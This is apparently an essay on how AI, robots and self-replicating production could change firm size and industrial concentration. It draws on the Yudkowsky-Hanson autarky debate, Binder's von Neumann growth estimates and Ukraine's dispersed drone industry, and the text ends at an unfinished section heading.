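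A firm that already trusts its managers may be more likely to buy them good software, which would produce the same pattern. To deal with this, the four economists used each firm's distance from the place where ERP originated. Distance affects how likely a firm is to adopt the software but shouldn't otherwise affect how much it trusts its managers. They used differences in telecommunications costs caused by regulation in a similar way. Both methods strengthened the results.

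Moving decisions down a hierarchy doesn't make the firm smaller, though. In 2025, 89% of large firms in the EU used ERP software but only 41% of small ones, according to The Brussels Times' *Large firms dominate EU e-business adoption, leaving small ones far behind*. Large companies are the main users of software that gives plant managers more freedom, and it may help them grow by relieving headquarters of decisions that headquarters would make badly.

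### Larger firms without larger plants

Large American firms began increasing their share of corporate assets before computers existed. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann, 2024) found that the largest 1% of corporations held about 70% of corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97% by the 2010s. The share held by the largest 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. Both groups include thousands of companies, so this long shift towards big firms doesn't mean that a few monopolies own everything.

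Concentration rose more in industries that spent more on research and information technology, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite as early evidence that computers favour central control. But the timing suggests that computers are at most part of the explanation. In manufacturing, concentration rose most before the 1970s, when few factories had a computer. Computers are a more likely cause in services, retail and wholesale, where concentration rose later.

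Plants have not grown in the same way. According to the US economic censuses, the average American factory had about 46 employees in 1997 and about 38 in 2012. Automation explains some of this fall, and a factory can make more with fewer workers, so output per plant may not have fallen. But the figures don't support the idea that larger manufacturing firms need more workers at each site.

Chang-Tai Hsieh and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg found in *The Industrial Revolution in Services* that leading American firms in services, retail and wholesale grew between 1977 and 2013 by entering more local markets rather than by employing more people at each site. The four biggest firms' share of American retail sales has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report, but shoppers still go to a shop nearby. Concrete makers similarly combined into fewer firms with more plants.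 A company that has worked out a good method can use software to copy it to every site, so information technology can make firms larger without centralising production.

### Could AI collect local knowledge?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to take this much further. They argue that Hayek was right in 1945 about the limits on central planners, but that AI can turn much local and tacit knowledge into data, and can process far more of it than any human manager can. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, each running one asset, such as a café. The managers do work that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They try harder if they own the café, because they could then carry on alone if the deal with headquarters fell through. Headquarters can coordinate the cafés better if it owns both.

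The result depends on two numbers. Let λ be how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters runs both cafés together. Let α be the share of the effort's ordinary value that the manager could still get when working alone. The model divides the gains by averaging what each party adds over every order in which they could join. This gives the manager an incentive proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do, leaving aside a part that is the same either way. Central ownership therefore gives managers the stronger incentive when:

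λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always tries harder as an owner, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better overall, though it isn't necessary. To meet it, coordination has to make managers' effort at least 1.6 times as valuable if they could get 20% of the value alone, and at least 3.4 times as valuable if they could get 80%.

That comparison applies only if headquarters can obtain the managers' knowledge. If it can't, owning the cafés gives it nothing extra, because a café is useless without someone who knows how to run it. Local ownership then works better, as Hayek would have expected. In the model, AI removes this protection for local ownership by turning the managers' knowledge into something headquarters can own.

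Headquarters also needs to be able to handle all that information. With N local sites, of which it can handle only K, the condition becomes:

λ > (N ÷ K) × [1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1)]

Suppose a company has 100 plants and α is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of ten of them, coordination has to make effort 12 times as valuable to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, 1.2 times is enough.

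Mrs. Fields Cookies did something like this in the 1980s with much simpler software. Headquarters used it to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. The company's co-founder said that managers were there to carry out the plan, not to make one. Each shop still baked its own cookies, so production stayed local while decisions moved to head office. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each shop would stock.

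The model may favour headquarters more than real industries do, because it assumes that local managers can coordinate only through headquarters. The small firms of Emilia-Romagna coordinate with one another, and AI could make that easier too by helping them find partners, compare prices and draft contracts. In Coase's terms, the model includes AI's effect on the cost of management but not on the cost of using the market.

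Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also consider limits on what AI can centralise. Systems that learn from past data handle common cases well but may fail on rare ones, so a workshop that repairs forty-year-old machines, for example, could keep an advantage. Communication delays favour local decisions when milliseconds matter, and laws may require a human to decide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

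### Expertise that a small shop could not hire

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply, Goldfarb accepts that AI could work this way but argues that it could also do the opposite. Tacit knowledge often sits at headquarters. A restaurant chain's head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while much of what its local managers do is already in the franchise manual. If AI makes head office's expertise available to everyone, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge can flow this way, but think headquarters will still have the advantage where coordination matters a lot.

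Two experiments bear on this disagreement. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support workers who received an AI assistant trained on earlier conversations with customers. The workers resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained most. The assistant apparently gave beginners some of the best workers' unwritten know-how. Goldfarb cites an innovation challenge in which individuals with AI matched teams without it, which suggests that a small firm can use AI in place of some of the staff it can't afford.

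Both results show AI spreading expertise, but they don't show who benefits. The customer-support company kept the assistant that had learned from its staff, and a worker who left to start a rival firm couldn't have taken it. A small firm that uses a public chatbot gets knowledge that its competitors can also get.

Suppose an AI service costing $2,000 a year could replace the expert who earns $150,000. The cost of expertise per unit would fall from 15 cents to a fifth of a cent in the large plant, and from $15 to 20 cents in the small one. The large plant's advantage would shrink from $14.85 a unit to about 20 cents, and the small plant could easily make up that difference if it were closer to its customers. This assumes that both plants get equally good advice. A large manufacturer has records from thousands of machines, and if AI trained on those records gives much better advice than a general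 service, the small plant is still at a disadvantage. How much private data improves the advice may therefore matter more than the price of AI.

Small shops could also lose some of the knowledge they have. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises a theoretical paper by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, in which people who learn in order to solve their own problems also add to the general knowledge that others use. If AI agents solve the problems instead, people have less reason to learn, and the shared knowledge could gradually disappear. This could happen in a factory where nobody learns to set up a machine by hand. The paper shows that such a collapse is possible in theory, but does not show that it has begun.

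### Which firms use AI?

Surveys consistently find that large firms use AI more than small ones. Ireland's Central Statistics Office reports a large gap, as does Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026), which relies on Eurostat figures. US Census Bureau figures, charted in Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size*, show a smaller gap.

| Technology | Small firms | Large firms | Ratio |
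|---|---|---|---|
| AI, Ireland, 2025 | 17% | 58% | 3.4 |
| AI, EU, 2024 | 11% | 41% | 3.7 |
| AI, US, August 2026 | About a fifth | Over a third | Roughly 2 |
| ERP software, EU, 2025 | 41% | 89% | 2.2 |
| Business-intelligence software, EU, 2025 | 11% | 69% | 6.3 |

The American row compares the very smallest firms with the largest, so its categories differ from the European ones. AI does not appear unusually hard for small firms to adopt. The adoption gap between large and small firms is wider for AI than for ERP, but narrower than for business-intelligence software, which analyses company data to support decisions and is the sort of tool a central manager would want.

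These surveys exaggerate the advantage of large firms, because a firm counts as a user if any part of it uses AI. If every employee had a 2% chance of introducing AI at work, whatever the size of the firm, about 8% of firms with four employees would count as users, compared with over 99% of firms with 250. The real gap is much smaller. Many workers may also use AI without their employer reporting it. In a separate survey of individuals, the share of American workers who use generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 41% in November 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). In the Census Bureau's survey, covering November 2025 to January 2026, only 18% of firms reported using it.

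Most firms that use AI have not reorganised around it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the source of the 18% figure, found that 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales. Inzonex reports that European manufacturers that use AI also tend to use it in the office, with 30% using it for marketing and sales and 27% for administration. So far, the surveys provide little evidence about how AI affects factories. They also don't measure who gains most from AI, so they would not show whether a small firm gains more from one good assistant than a large firm does from dozens, which is possible.

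### Robots in the factory

Large firms led in adopting industrial robots even before recent advances in AI. Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo studied 55,390 French manufacturing firms and found that only 598 of them, about 1%, bought robots between 2010 and 2015, but those firms employed about 20% of the workers. Robots of that generation needed specialists to program each movement and often a fenced-off area to work in. Like moulds and dies, they had a high set-up cost and suited long production runs.

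General-purpose robots could reduce this cost, because a new job might need only new instructions. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a model for controlling robots (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). Mercedes-Benz tested it on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, using humanoid robots from the American company Apptronik. The robots moved loose metal brackets from bins to the right containers with a 96% success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). One AI model kept track of the whole job while another controlled the arms and hands.

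The trial shows that a general-purpose robot can do a real factory job, though sorting brackets is one of the simpler ones. The robot's economic value is harder to judge because DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the task took or the speed of the line, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* ("DeepMind releases Gemini Robotics 2.5", 2026). A robot that succeeds 96% of the time but works at half a person's speed might still be too expensive.

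Suppose the 96% applies to each bracket and a robot handles 500 a day, leaving 20 for a person to sort out. A plant with 20 such robots would have 400 failures a day, which at a minute each would keep one technician busy for most of a shift. A workshop with a single robot would have only 20 minutes of such work, but the failures would come at unpredictable times, so someone would have to stay nearby all day. Large plants therefore get more out of robots that are good but not fully reliable, though this advantage disappears as the failure rate falls towards zero.

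Large manufacturers can also reuse what they learn at one plant in others. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes-Benz tests new production methods at its Berlin-Marienfelde site and intends to use them across its European and American plants. An independent workshop has to wait for a supplier to sell it something similar.

But robot makers are developing products that such a supplier could sell. Google wants one model to run on many companies' robots, and is working with Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. If a robot learns a task in one factory and Google adds that skill to a model anyone can rent, small workshops would benefit too. Remote operators could handle the remaining failures, with one technician serving twenty workshops instead of twenty robots in one factory. Plants could then be small and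 independently owned, but unable to run without the company that supplies the model and the operators.

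## What would change if factories could build copies of themselves?

If a workshop's robots could produce more robots, and the machines, materials and energy that robots need, the workshop could expand without buying anything. Goods made this way might be very cheap, and a small group with such equipment might outgrow the rest of the world.

### A group that makes all its own inputs

Yudkowsky's "Total Nano Domination" starts from the history of computing. People have long used computers to design better computers, yet no company or country has turned an early lead into control of the world. Someone with brilliant software still has to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a power company, and can't improve either of them. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology might turn out differently:

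1. A factory that builds with atoms could use raw materials found almost anywhere, and if it could make solar cells, it could also supply its own energy.
2. Its owners would therefore have little need to trade with the rest of the economy.
3. Owners who make all their own inputs can apply their improvements to every stage of production, and keep them secret.
4. Each improvement helps them make the next, so they can pull away from rivals who started level with them.

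His earlier post on Douglas Engelbart gives numbers for the third step. If a group makes its own work 50% more productive, but that work accounts for only 1% of the progress the group relies on, its overall progress rises by just 0.5%. Five such improvements would put it 2.5% ahead. If the group relied on nobody else, the same five improvements would put it ahead by a factor of 7.6.

Yudkowsky concluded that races between such groups would be unstable. Today, a laboratory that demonstrates a 50% better battery may wait years for someone to build a factory to make it, and often nobody does. If armies could rebuild their weapons in minutes, news of that battery might start a military crisis. He also guessed that a modern computer sent back to 1950 would not let its owner take over the world, because nobody there could make another. A nanofactory sent back with a library of designs might, because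 it would contain its own supply chain.

### Weapons, missing parts and bugs

Yudkowsky then raised several objections to his own story. He imagined a hundred groups racing to build tiny self-copying machines, with one succeeding a week before the rest. Robert Freitas had calculated that some machines of this kind could spread across the Earth in two days. But even with a huge number of them, the group would still need weapons or some other means of governing people, and a week might not be nearly long enough to design those.

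He also pointed out that a machine can be partly self-copying. It might make 25%, 50%, 90% or even 99% of itself and still need one expensive computer chip from outside. If 25 countries were racing to develop self-replication and sharing some of their results, no country would suddenly have it while the others had nothing. By the time one country's machines could copy themselves entirely from prepared chemicals, other countries would have similar machines that were still built on assembly lines. The other countries' nuclear missiles would also deter an attack with crude nanotechnology.

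He expected progress to be gradual mainly because of debugging. He thought Drexler's *Nanosystems* was properly cautious except in assuming that a broken component fails at once, visibly and without side effects. Programmers already control every bit in a computer, yet it takes millions of them around the world to make the bits do what people want. So even a group that could manufacture things for free might need the rest of the world's engineers.

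Given these large concessions, Yudkowsky was willing to believe in a smooth path to nanotechnology in which no country ever gains a sudden advantage. He thought the danger would return if people could copy researchers as well as factories. His example was "uploads", human minds simulated on a computer. If they ran at 10,000 times human speed, a team with a fifty-minute lead would have almost a year of extra research time. The team would also no longer need outside engineers to find its bugs.

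Hanson asked whether this scenario assumed that a team could make everything on site with little loss of efficiency. Yudkowsky replied that material production wasn't the point, because a cubic metre of nanocomputers and a megawatt of electricity might be enough to run the researchers. The scenario therefore depends less on self-copying factories than his title suggests, since a team that already had the computers could gain its lead without building anything else.

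### The case against going it alone

Hanson's essay "Dreams of Autarky" (autarky means doing without trade) makes roughly this argument in its full version:

1. Until a few centuries ago, most people lived in small groups that made nearly everything they used.
2. People have since become rich by specialising and trading, and the gains far outweigh the cost of moving goods around the world.
3. Specialists who work near one another are much better at improving their specialty, and advances in one place depend on advances everywhere else.
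4. A group that cuts itself off loses all this, so it falls behind similar groups that keep trading.

Hanson accepted that small isolated groups become more capable as technology improves, but small connected groups do too, and he thought they would remain far more capable. His example was computer chips, which become harder to improve with each generation. The industry keeps improving them because a richer world can spend more on the work. An isolated team would face the same difficulty with only its own budget.

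He also doubted that nanotechnology alone would make factories self-sufficient. Precise control of atoms would directly cut only the cost of physical capital, which he put at about a third of manufacturing costs. To save the rest, the factory would have to run itself and handle quality control, waste and recovery from errors, which required AI far beyond anything that existed in 1999. This is the most dated part of the essay, because AI has since come much closer to doing such work.

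In the essay, Hanson attributed the appeal of self-sufficiency to human evolution. Because human minds developed in self-sufficient tribes, people may find it hard to appreciate how much they now depend on strangers. He saw the same mistake in plans for space colonies and private legal systems. Evolution could explain why futurists like self-sufficiency, but it can't show that any particular forecast is wrong. Hanson said high levels of self-sufficiency were physically possible, and the question was whether people would find them worthwhile.

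His historical evidence is stronger. When regions were isolated from one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly. But none of them had vastly better technology than everyone else, so this evidence doesn't rule out that a large enough lead could outweigh the disadvantages of isolation.

In the comments, the two agreed that automation would probably increase gradually. Hanson added that highly automated production would not have to be local, because each group could automate the stages it knew best and ship parts to the others. Yudkowsky answered that a typical computer doesn't send its hard calculations to faster, specialised chips elsewhere, even though sending data costs almost nothing. The growth of cloud computing has since weakened that argument.

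### How fast would an isolated group have to grow?

Both arguments can be correct, because they make different assumptions about the size of the technological lead. Suppose a group that trades with nobody starts with a millionth of the world's productive capacity. The rest of the world doubles its capacity every 15 years, which is Hanson's figure for the growth of the world economy over the last century or so. The group needs to gain about twenty doublings on everyone else:

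| Group's doubling time | Time to overtake the rest of the world |
|---|---|
| 20 years | Never |
| 5 years | 150 years |
| 1 year | 21 years |
| 1 month | 20 months |
| 1 week | 20 weeks |

If isolation made the group half as productive, its doubling time might rise from one week to two, and it would overtake the world in 40 weeks instead of 20. The same loss of productivity would keep a group that would otherwise have doubled every ten years from ever catching up. Hanson's gains from trade would therefore decide the outcome if the group's lead were modest, but would hardly matter if it were enormous.

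The table assumes that nobody else gets the technology, which is hard to believe over 21 years. Engineers change jobs, spies steal designs and rivals learn a lot just from knowing that something works. The assumption is more believable over 20 weeks, but the group would still need land, energy and materials for a million times as much equipment, and its neighbours would probably notice.

A company can also trade while keeping secrets, as most do. It could buy every ordinary input from the world economy and share none of its own improvements. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought it gave only a small advantage, because most of the company's progress would still come from outside, where rivals could get it too.

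### What makes the first mover's advantage large or sudden?

Hanson did not rule out a dangerous lead. In the fifth of his "Five Nanotech Social Scenarios", a local plant can copy itself in much less than a year. He thought the design problem looked very hard, but that solving it could give the first company or army a "large and sudden, and hence destabilizing, cost advantage". Four things would determine how large and how sudden:

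- **Costs just before the breakthrough.** If ordinary factories already make a product for $2 and self-copied ones make it for $1, the leader's costs are half of its rivals'. If ordinary factories charge $100, they are a hundredth.
- **Reproduction time.** A plant that copies itself in a week changes the balance far sooner than one that takes ten months.
- **The leader's head start.** A rival who is a few days behind gives the leader little time to use the advantage.
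- **Available designs.** Cheap factories are of little use until someone has designed products for them.

The leader's advantage depends on both its head start and how long a plant takes to copy itself. Until a rival enters, the leader's stock of plants grows by a factor of 2^(head start ÷ reproduction time). With a six-month head start, the stock would grow by only 41% if reproduction took a year, but it would grow 64-fold if reproduction took a month and 67-million-fold if it took a week, provided there were enough materials.

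Yudkowsky's concession about partial copying applies to the first item in the list. If many countries have machines that make 90% of themselves, production will already be cheap by the time one country reaches 100%, so the last step will save less.

### The part that a machine can't make

Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of a production system's parts and inputs that the system can make itself. The 3D printers in Prusa's factory have some closure because they print plastic parts for new printers, but the company has to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods or make them by other means. Builders of self-copying printers call these parts "vitamins" because the machine needs them but can't make them.

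Suppose a complete machine costs $100,000, and that its owner spends $1 million on parts for new ones. If existing machines make their share of each new machine for nothing:

number of new machines = budget ÷ [price × (1 − closure)]

| Closure, by value | Bought parts per machine | New machines for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 | 10 |
| 25% | $75,000 | 13 |
| 50% | $50,000 | 20 |
| 90% | $10,000 | 100 |
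| 99% | $1,000 | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | $100 | 10,000 |

With the same budget, an owner can get ten times as many machines if each makes 90% of itself as if it makes none of itself, and a hundred times as many if each makes 99%. The last few per cent therefore matter most. Raising closure, the share of itself that a machine makes, from 25% to 50% gives the owner 50% more machines, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% gives ten times as many. This makes Yudkowsky's picture of gradual progress somewhat less reassuring, because steady technical work could still cause a sudden jump in the number of machines as closure approaches 100%.

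In practice, build time would reduce the jump. If a machine needs a year to make its share of the parts for one new machine, ten machines can become only twenty by the end of the year, even if the owner can afford the remaining parts for 10,000. Once closure is high, extra money no longer speeds up growth. Growth depends instead on how quickly the machines work and how much energy and material is available.

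Measuring closure by value can also make a machine look more independent than it is. A machine might make 99.9% of itself by value and still need a $100 chip that nobody will sell to its owner. A stockpile of chips would run out quickly. If the machines doubled every month, an owner who started with one machine and 1,000 spare chips would run out in just under ten months, and ten times as many chips would add only a little over three months.

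### An economy that copies itself

The world economy already makes all of its own machines, but it can't manufacture workers. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that this has always held back physical production, since more factories are useless without people to staff them. If AI and robots could do all human work, the economy could make every input it needs. Binder sets out the full calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026).

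The calculation uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. Other official data give the equipment and buildings that each industry needs and how fast they wear out. From these, Binder works out the Von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann. This is the fastest rate at which an economy can keep growing if it puts all its output back into production. It is the largest value of g for which every industry's output covers three uses:

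x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. Ax is what the industries use up in production, such as the electricity used to make steel. Dx is the equipment that replaces what wears out, and gBx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. The doubling time is about 0.69 ÷ g.

For example, an economy with a single industry might have $1 million of machines, which make $800,000 of new machines a year. It uses up $300,000 of the new machines as inputs and needs another $100,000 to replace those that wear out. The remaining $400,000 lets it grow by 40% a year, so it doubles in about 21 months. With the 398 industries Binder used, the calculation also finds the best mix. Construction rises from about 5% of output to 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. Robots and data centres together make up only 2%.

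Binder started with free labour and then added one complication at a time. These are the resulting doubling times:

| Included so far | Running around the clock with normal stoppages | Running every hour without a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and replacement of fossil fuels | 12 months | 7 months |
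| Delays in construction and delivery | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

He expects an automated economy to fall between the two columns. With full automation and full reinvestment, it would double every 9 to 14 months. Coarser tables for other rich countries gave an average of about 16 months with free labour and equipment used as it is today. That average leaves out Britain and Ireland because of problems with their data. Germany was the slowest, at about 21 months.

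In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar had already used two simpler methods to estimate that the number of robots would first double in about a year. They noted that American manufacturers produce roughly half as much value in a year as their physical capital is worth, so the capital could replace itself in about two years. They thought that running factories day and night would make up for the cost of replacing labour, and that better management by AI could cut the time to between a quarter and a half of that, or a year at most.

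Their other method is to estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would take five months. They raised the estimate to one or two years because new factories have to be built too, and building them in a hurry is expensive. They then halved it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the robot's price.

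The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. The two methods both give a figure of one year only after adjustments for which Davidson and Hadshar had little data, and they describe their work as a rough research note. They also thank Binder for suggesting the method based on physical capital, so his later result is a more careful version of that method, not an independent check. It does fix one serious weakness by using detailed tables that account for the fact that a biscuit factory can't produce lathes.

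Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. If the whole economy's past learning is a guide, the growth rate would double after about three doublings in the number of robots. The first three doublings might take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months, which would multiply the number of robots by 512 in just over five years. They suggest that doubling times might eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that complex things can copy themselves quickly, but not that industrial equipment such as power stations can be built at that speed.

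### Would it happen that fast?

Binder's growth rate applies to an economy that already concentrates on producing machinery and metal. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services, and far too few machine tools, to grow at that rate. In Binder's later modelling of the transition, which his article summarises, electricity generation takes about four years to double after full automation and another two to double again. Investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, so prices of physical goods would rise at first.

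He answers several other objections. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, workers released from the other nineteen could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This works if most people can learn the remaining task. If the task is maintaining a chip factory, former drivers won't be much help for at least some years. He also expects regulation to slow growth without stopping it, because some country would always be tempted to allow the robots. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews nine arguments against growth about ten times faster than today's, and it also treats regulation and production bottlenecks as separate objections.

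The results are more sensitive to some costs than Binder's article suggests. In his detailed figures, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18, although the article says such a rise would not affect growth significantly. Growth would still be extraordinarily fast, but the change is large. Energy could matter as much. Oil would run short after one or two doublings, and an economy powered by solar panels with four hours of battery storage would take about 18 months to double, not counting construction delays. Binder agreed with a reader who objected that four hours of storage was nowhere near enough for a reliable supply.

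Another reader asked who would buy all these goods, since people want only so many cars. Binder's calculation doesn't depend on consumer demand, because the output is mostly more factories. But the owners would build those factories only if they wanted something that requires a vast industrial base, such as winning an arms race. Binder argues that competition would force countries and companies to reinvest most of their output. If they reinvested half, he expects a doubling time of 20 months.

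A comment posted with Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), says that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables measure how quickly today's equipment could reproduce if nothing else got in the way, and the results depend mostly on the assumption that AI can do all the work.

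The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises earlier forecasts for relying on the AK model. In the model's simplest form, output is always proportional to capital, so doubling the number of machines doubles the output. The essay also predicts that AI will speed up progress, but by far less than these forecasts suggest. Binder uses much more detailed data than a model with one kind of capital would, but his equation still assumes that each industry's output is proportional to its capital.

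### How small could a self-sufficient economy be?

In these estimates, an entire economy copies itself, including its mines, steel mills, power stations and chip factories. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that any single robot could copy itself, and expect a whole set of factories to do it together. Such growth fits Hanson's essay quite well, because an economy that divides labour worldwide could double every year without any small group breaking away from it.

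Yudkowsky's scenario depends on how small a group could be and still grow like this alone. Binder's equation can't be used to find that minimum size, because dividing every figure in x by a million leaves the two sides balanced and the growth rate unchanged, so a garage would get the same doubling time as the United States.

Real plants don't shrink so easily. An economy can at first become smaller by having fewer plants of each kind. Once it has only one steel mill, it has to build a smaller mill, which needs more equipment per ton of steel under the two-thirds law. In the one-industry economy above, cutting plants to an eighth of their normal size would double the equipment needed for each unit of output. The $1 million of machines would make $400,000 a year, leaving $150,000 for growth after inputs and wear. Doubling would then take 4.6 years instead of 21 months. With plants a thousandth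 of the normal size, output would fall to $80,000, less than the $100,000 needed to replace worn-out machines, so the economy would shrink to nothing.

The industry with the largest indivisible plant would probably set the minimum size of the economy. Suppose the smallest practical steel mill produces $100 million of steel a year and steel makes up 7% of output. The economy then needs a total output of about $1.4 billion a year to use all the mill's steel. If the smallest practical chip factory produces $5 billion of chips a year and chips make up 1% of output, the minimum rises to $500 billion. These figures are invented, but they show how a product that makes up very little of the economy can determine its minimum size.

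Input-output tables also don't reveal a shortage of one special machine, because they group thousands of different products into one industry and treat them as interchangeable. When a reader suggested that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, Binder answered that chip-making needs only a small share of total capital, and that producers could make up for long waits by expanding early. He admitted that he might have missed bottlenecks within a larger industry. His model also leaves out foreign trade, though American factories import many of their parts. It shows how fast a self-sufficient America could grow with American methods, but not whether America could make every part itself.

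If a larger economy also grows faster for each unit of equipment, small groups are at a further disadvantage. One of Erdil and Besiroglu's three reasons to expect explosive growth is that when AI workers can multiply along with machines, the economy may return to increasing returns to scale, where doubling all the inputs more than doubles the output. That would speed up growth worldwide, but it would help a large network of traders more than an isolated laboratory.

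New technology could reduce the minimum size of a self-sufficient industrial system. A general-purpose plant might do the work of fifty specialised ones, and cheap robots could make small mills worth running. Davidson and Hadshar also point out that small things are quicker to build, which is partly why some bacteria can double within hours. A bacterium is a self-sufficient factory far smaller than a grain of sand, but it makes little apart from more bacteria. A human-built system would have to make a much wider range of things, including motors, chips and power lines. Until somebody builds a compact system that can do this, the smallest group that could be self-sufficient is probably a very large country or an alliance, and even that would have to start making many things it now imports.

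## When assembly is dispersed, who controls the parts, machines and designs?

A workshop can buy its parts instead of making them. An extreme case is the "nanoblocks" that Yudkowsky suggested in his 2008 debate with Hanson. A household could turn its supply of these small units into a ladder in the morning and a bed at night, using designs from anywhere in the world. Yudkowsky didn't discuss who would make the blocks, but every household would want enormous numbers of the same unit, which would suit a giant specialised factory.

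Hanson also expected that if most homes had small general-purpose plants, any company that owned the standards for them would hold "a commanding position in the economy", as Intel and Microsoft did with PCs. In the 1980s many companies learned to assemble computers compatible with IBM's. Competition kept their profits low, but nearly all of them bought processors based on Intel's design and an operating system from Microsoft. Customers wanted the type of computer with the most programs, and their purchases gave programmers more reason to write for it. A similar market could develop for home factories if designs written for one model didn't work on another.

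Dispersing assembly can leave the earlier stages of production as concentrated as before, or make them more concentrated. Suppose 500 firms each assemble 14,000 drones a year, every drone has four motors, and the tooling for a motor factory costs $5 million a year. A firm that made only its own 56,000 motors would spend $89 on tooling for each one, while a supplier that made all 28 million would spend 18 cents. A single company that assembled all the drones could make its own motors as cheaply as the supplier, but none of the 500 small firms could.

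Some products can be made without depending on a single supplier. Desktop 3D printers use plastic filament from many competing suppliers and file formats that no company controls, so a print farm that has a dispute with one supplier can switch to another. This independence is harder to achieve for drones and chips.

### Hundreds of drone makers

Ukraine had only a handful of drone manufacturers before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Savchii and Schönborn's *Ukraine's Defense Tech Industry* counts about 1,500 defence-technology companies by 2025, about 500 of which make aerial drones. Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues, in a study of the drone-component market, put the number of firms making uncrewed systems of all kinds at over 900. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, reports that 183 companies entered Ukraine's aircraft industry in 2024, nearly all because of drones, and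 another 107 in the first four months of 2025. Most are small, and even the ten aerial-drone firms with the highest known revenue in 2024 had between 58 and 1,075 employees each.

Estimates of Ukraine's drone output rise steeply but don't agree. Savchii and Schönborn give 600,000 aerial drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. For 2026, Meduza's *Why Ukraine's defense industry may have hit a ceiling* (2026), summarising Wall Street Journal reporting, gives an expected total of about 7 million. President Volodymyr Zelensky had claimed in July that the country was already making 10 million a year (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). He may have been describing capacity, because researchers had put potential output at up to 10 million in 2025, so 7 million is probably the better guide to actual production.

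Official purchases have grown faster still. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the ministry's procurement agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, an increase of about 270%. This figure measures deliveries to one buyer, which can grow faster than production if the agency takes over purchases that army units and volunteers used to make.

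Assembly is spread out partly because it is cheap. The most common drone is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, which a pilot steers through a live video link and usually crashes into the target. It costs about $500, and a team can put one together without expensive machinery. Funding was also local for a time. Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal* describes how, in 2023, cities could pass income tax they had collected to the army units registered there, which spent it on drones from manufacturers they chose. Around the end of that year, the government redirected the tax to the central budget.

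Makers also gain a lot from being near the front. Russian jamming changes so often that workshops inside army units test new radio parts and adapt their drones every week. A Ukrainian analyst quoted in ABC News' *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal* (2026) said that domestic makers can redesign a drone or part within days, while a change can take months to pass through a foreign supply chain. In Ukraine the designs are often as local as the assembly and the parts come from far away, whereas Yudkowsky expected local production and global design.

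Russian strikes are another reason for the industry to stay dispersed, since losing one of a hundred equal workshops removes only 1% of capacity. The strikes also make it hard for companies to grow. Meduza reports that property owners don't want drone makers as tenants because their buildings could become targets, and that skilled workers have gone abroad or to the front. Some companies are now setting up production in Britain, Germany, Estonia and the United States, where they can also find more investors. Nico Woods, a former US Navy officer who advised the Ukrainian government on defence production, complained that many of the firms only add to the competition for funding.

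Dispersal varies by type of drone. A Kyiv School of Economics study, reported in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's top defense market segments more than doubled to $6.8 Billion*, found many manufacturers competing to sell similar FPV drones, but a more concentrated market for reusable bombers, where buyers favour a few proven models.

### What the drone makers still import

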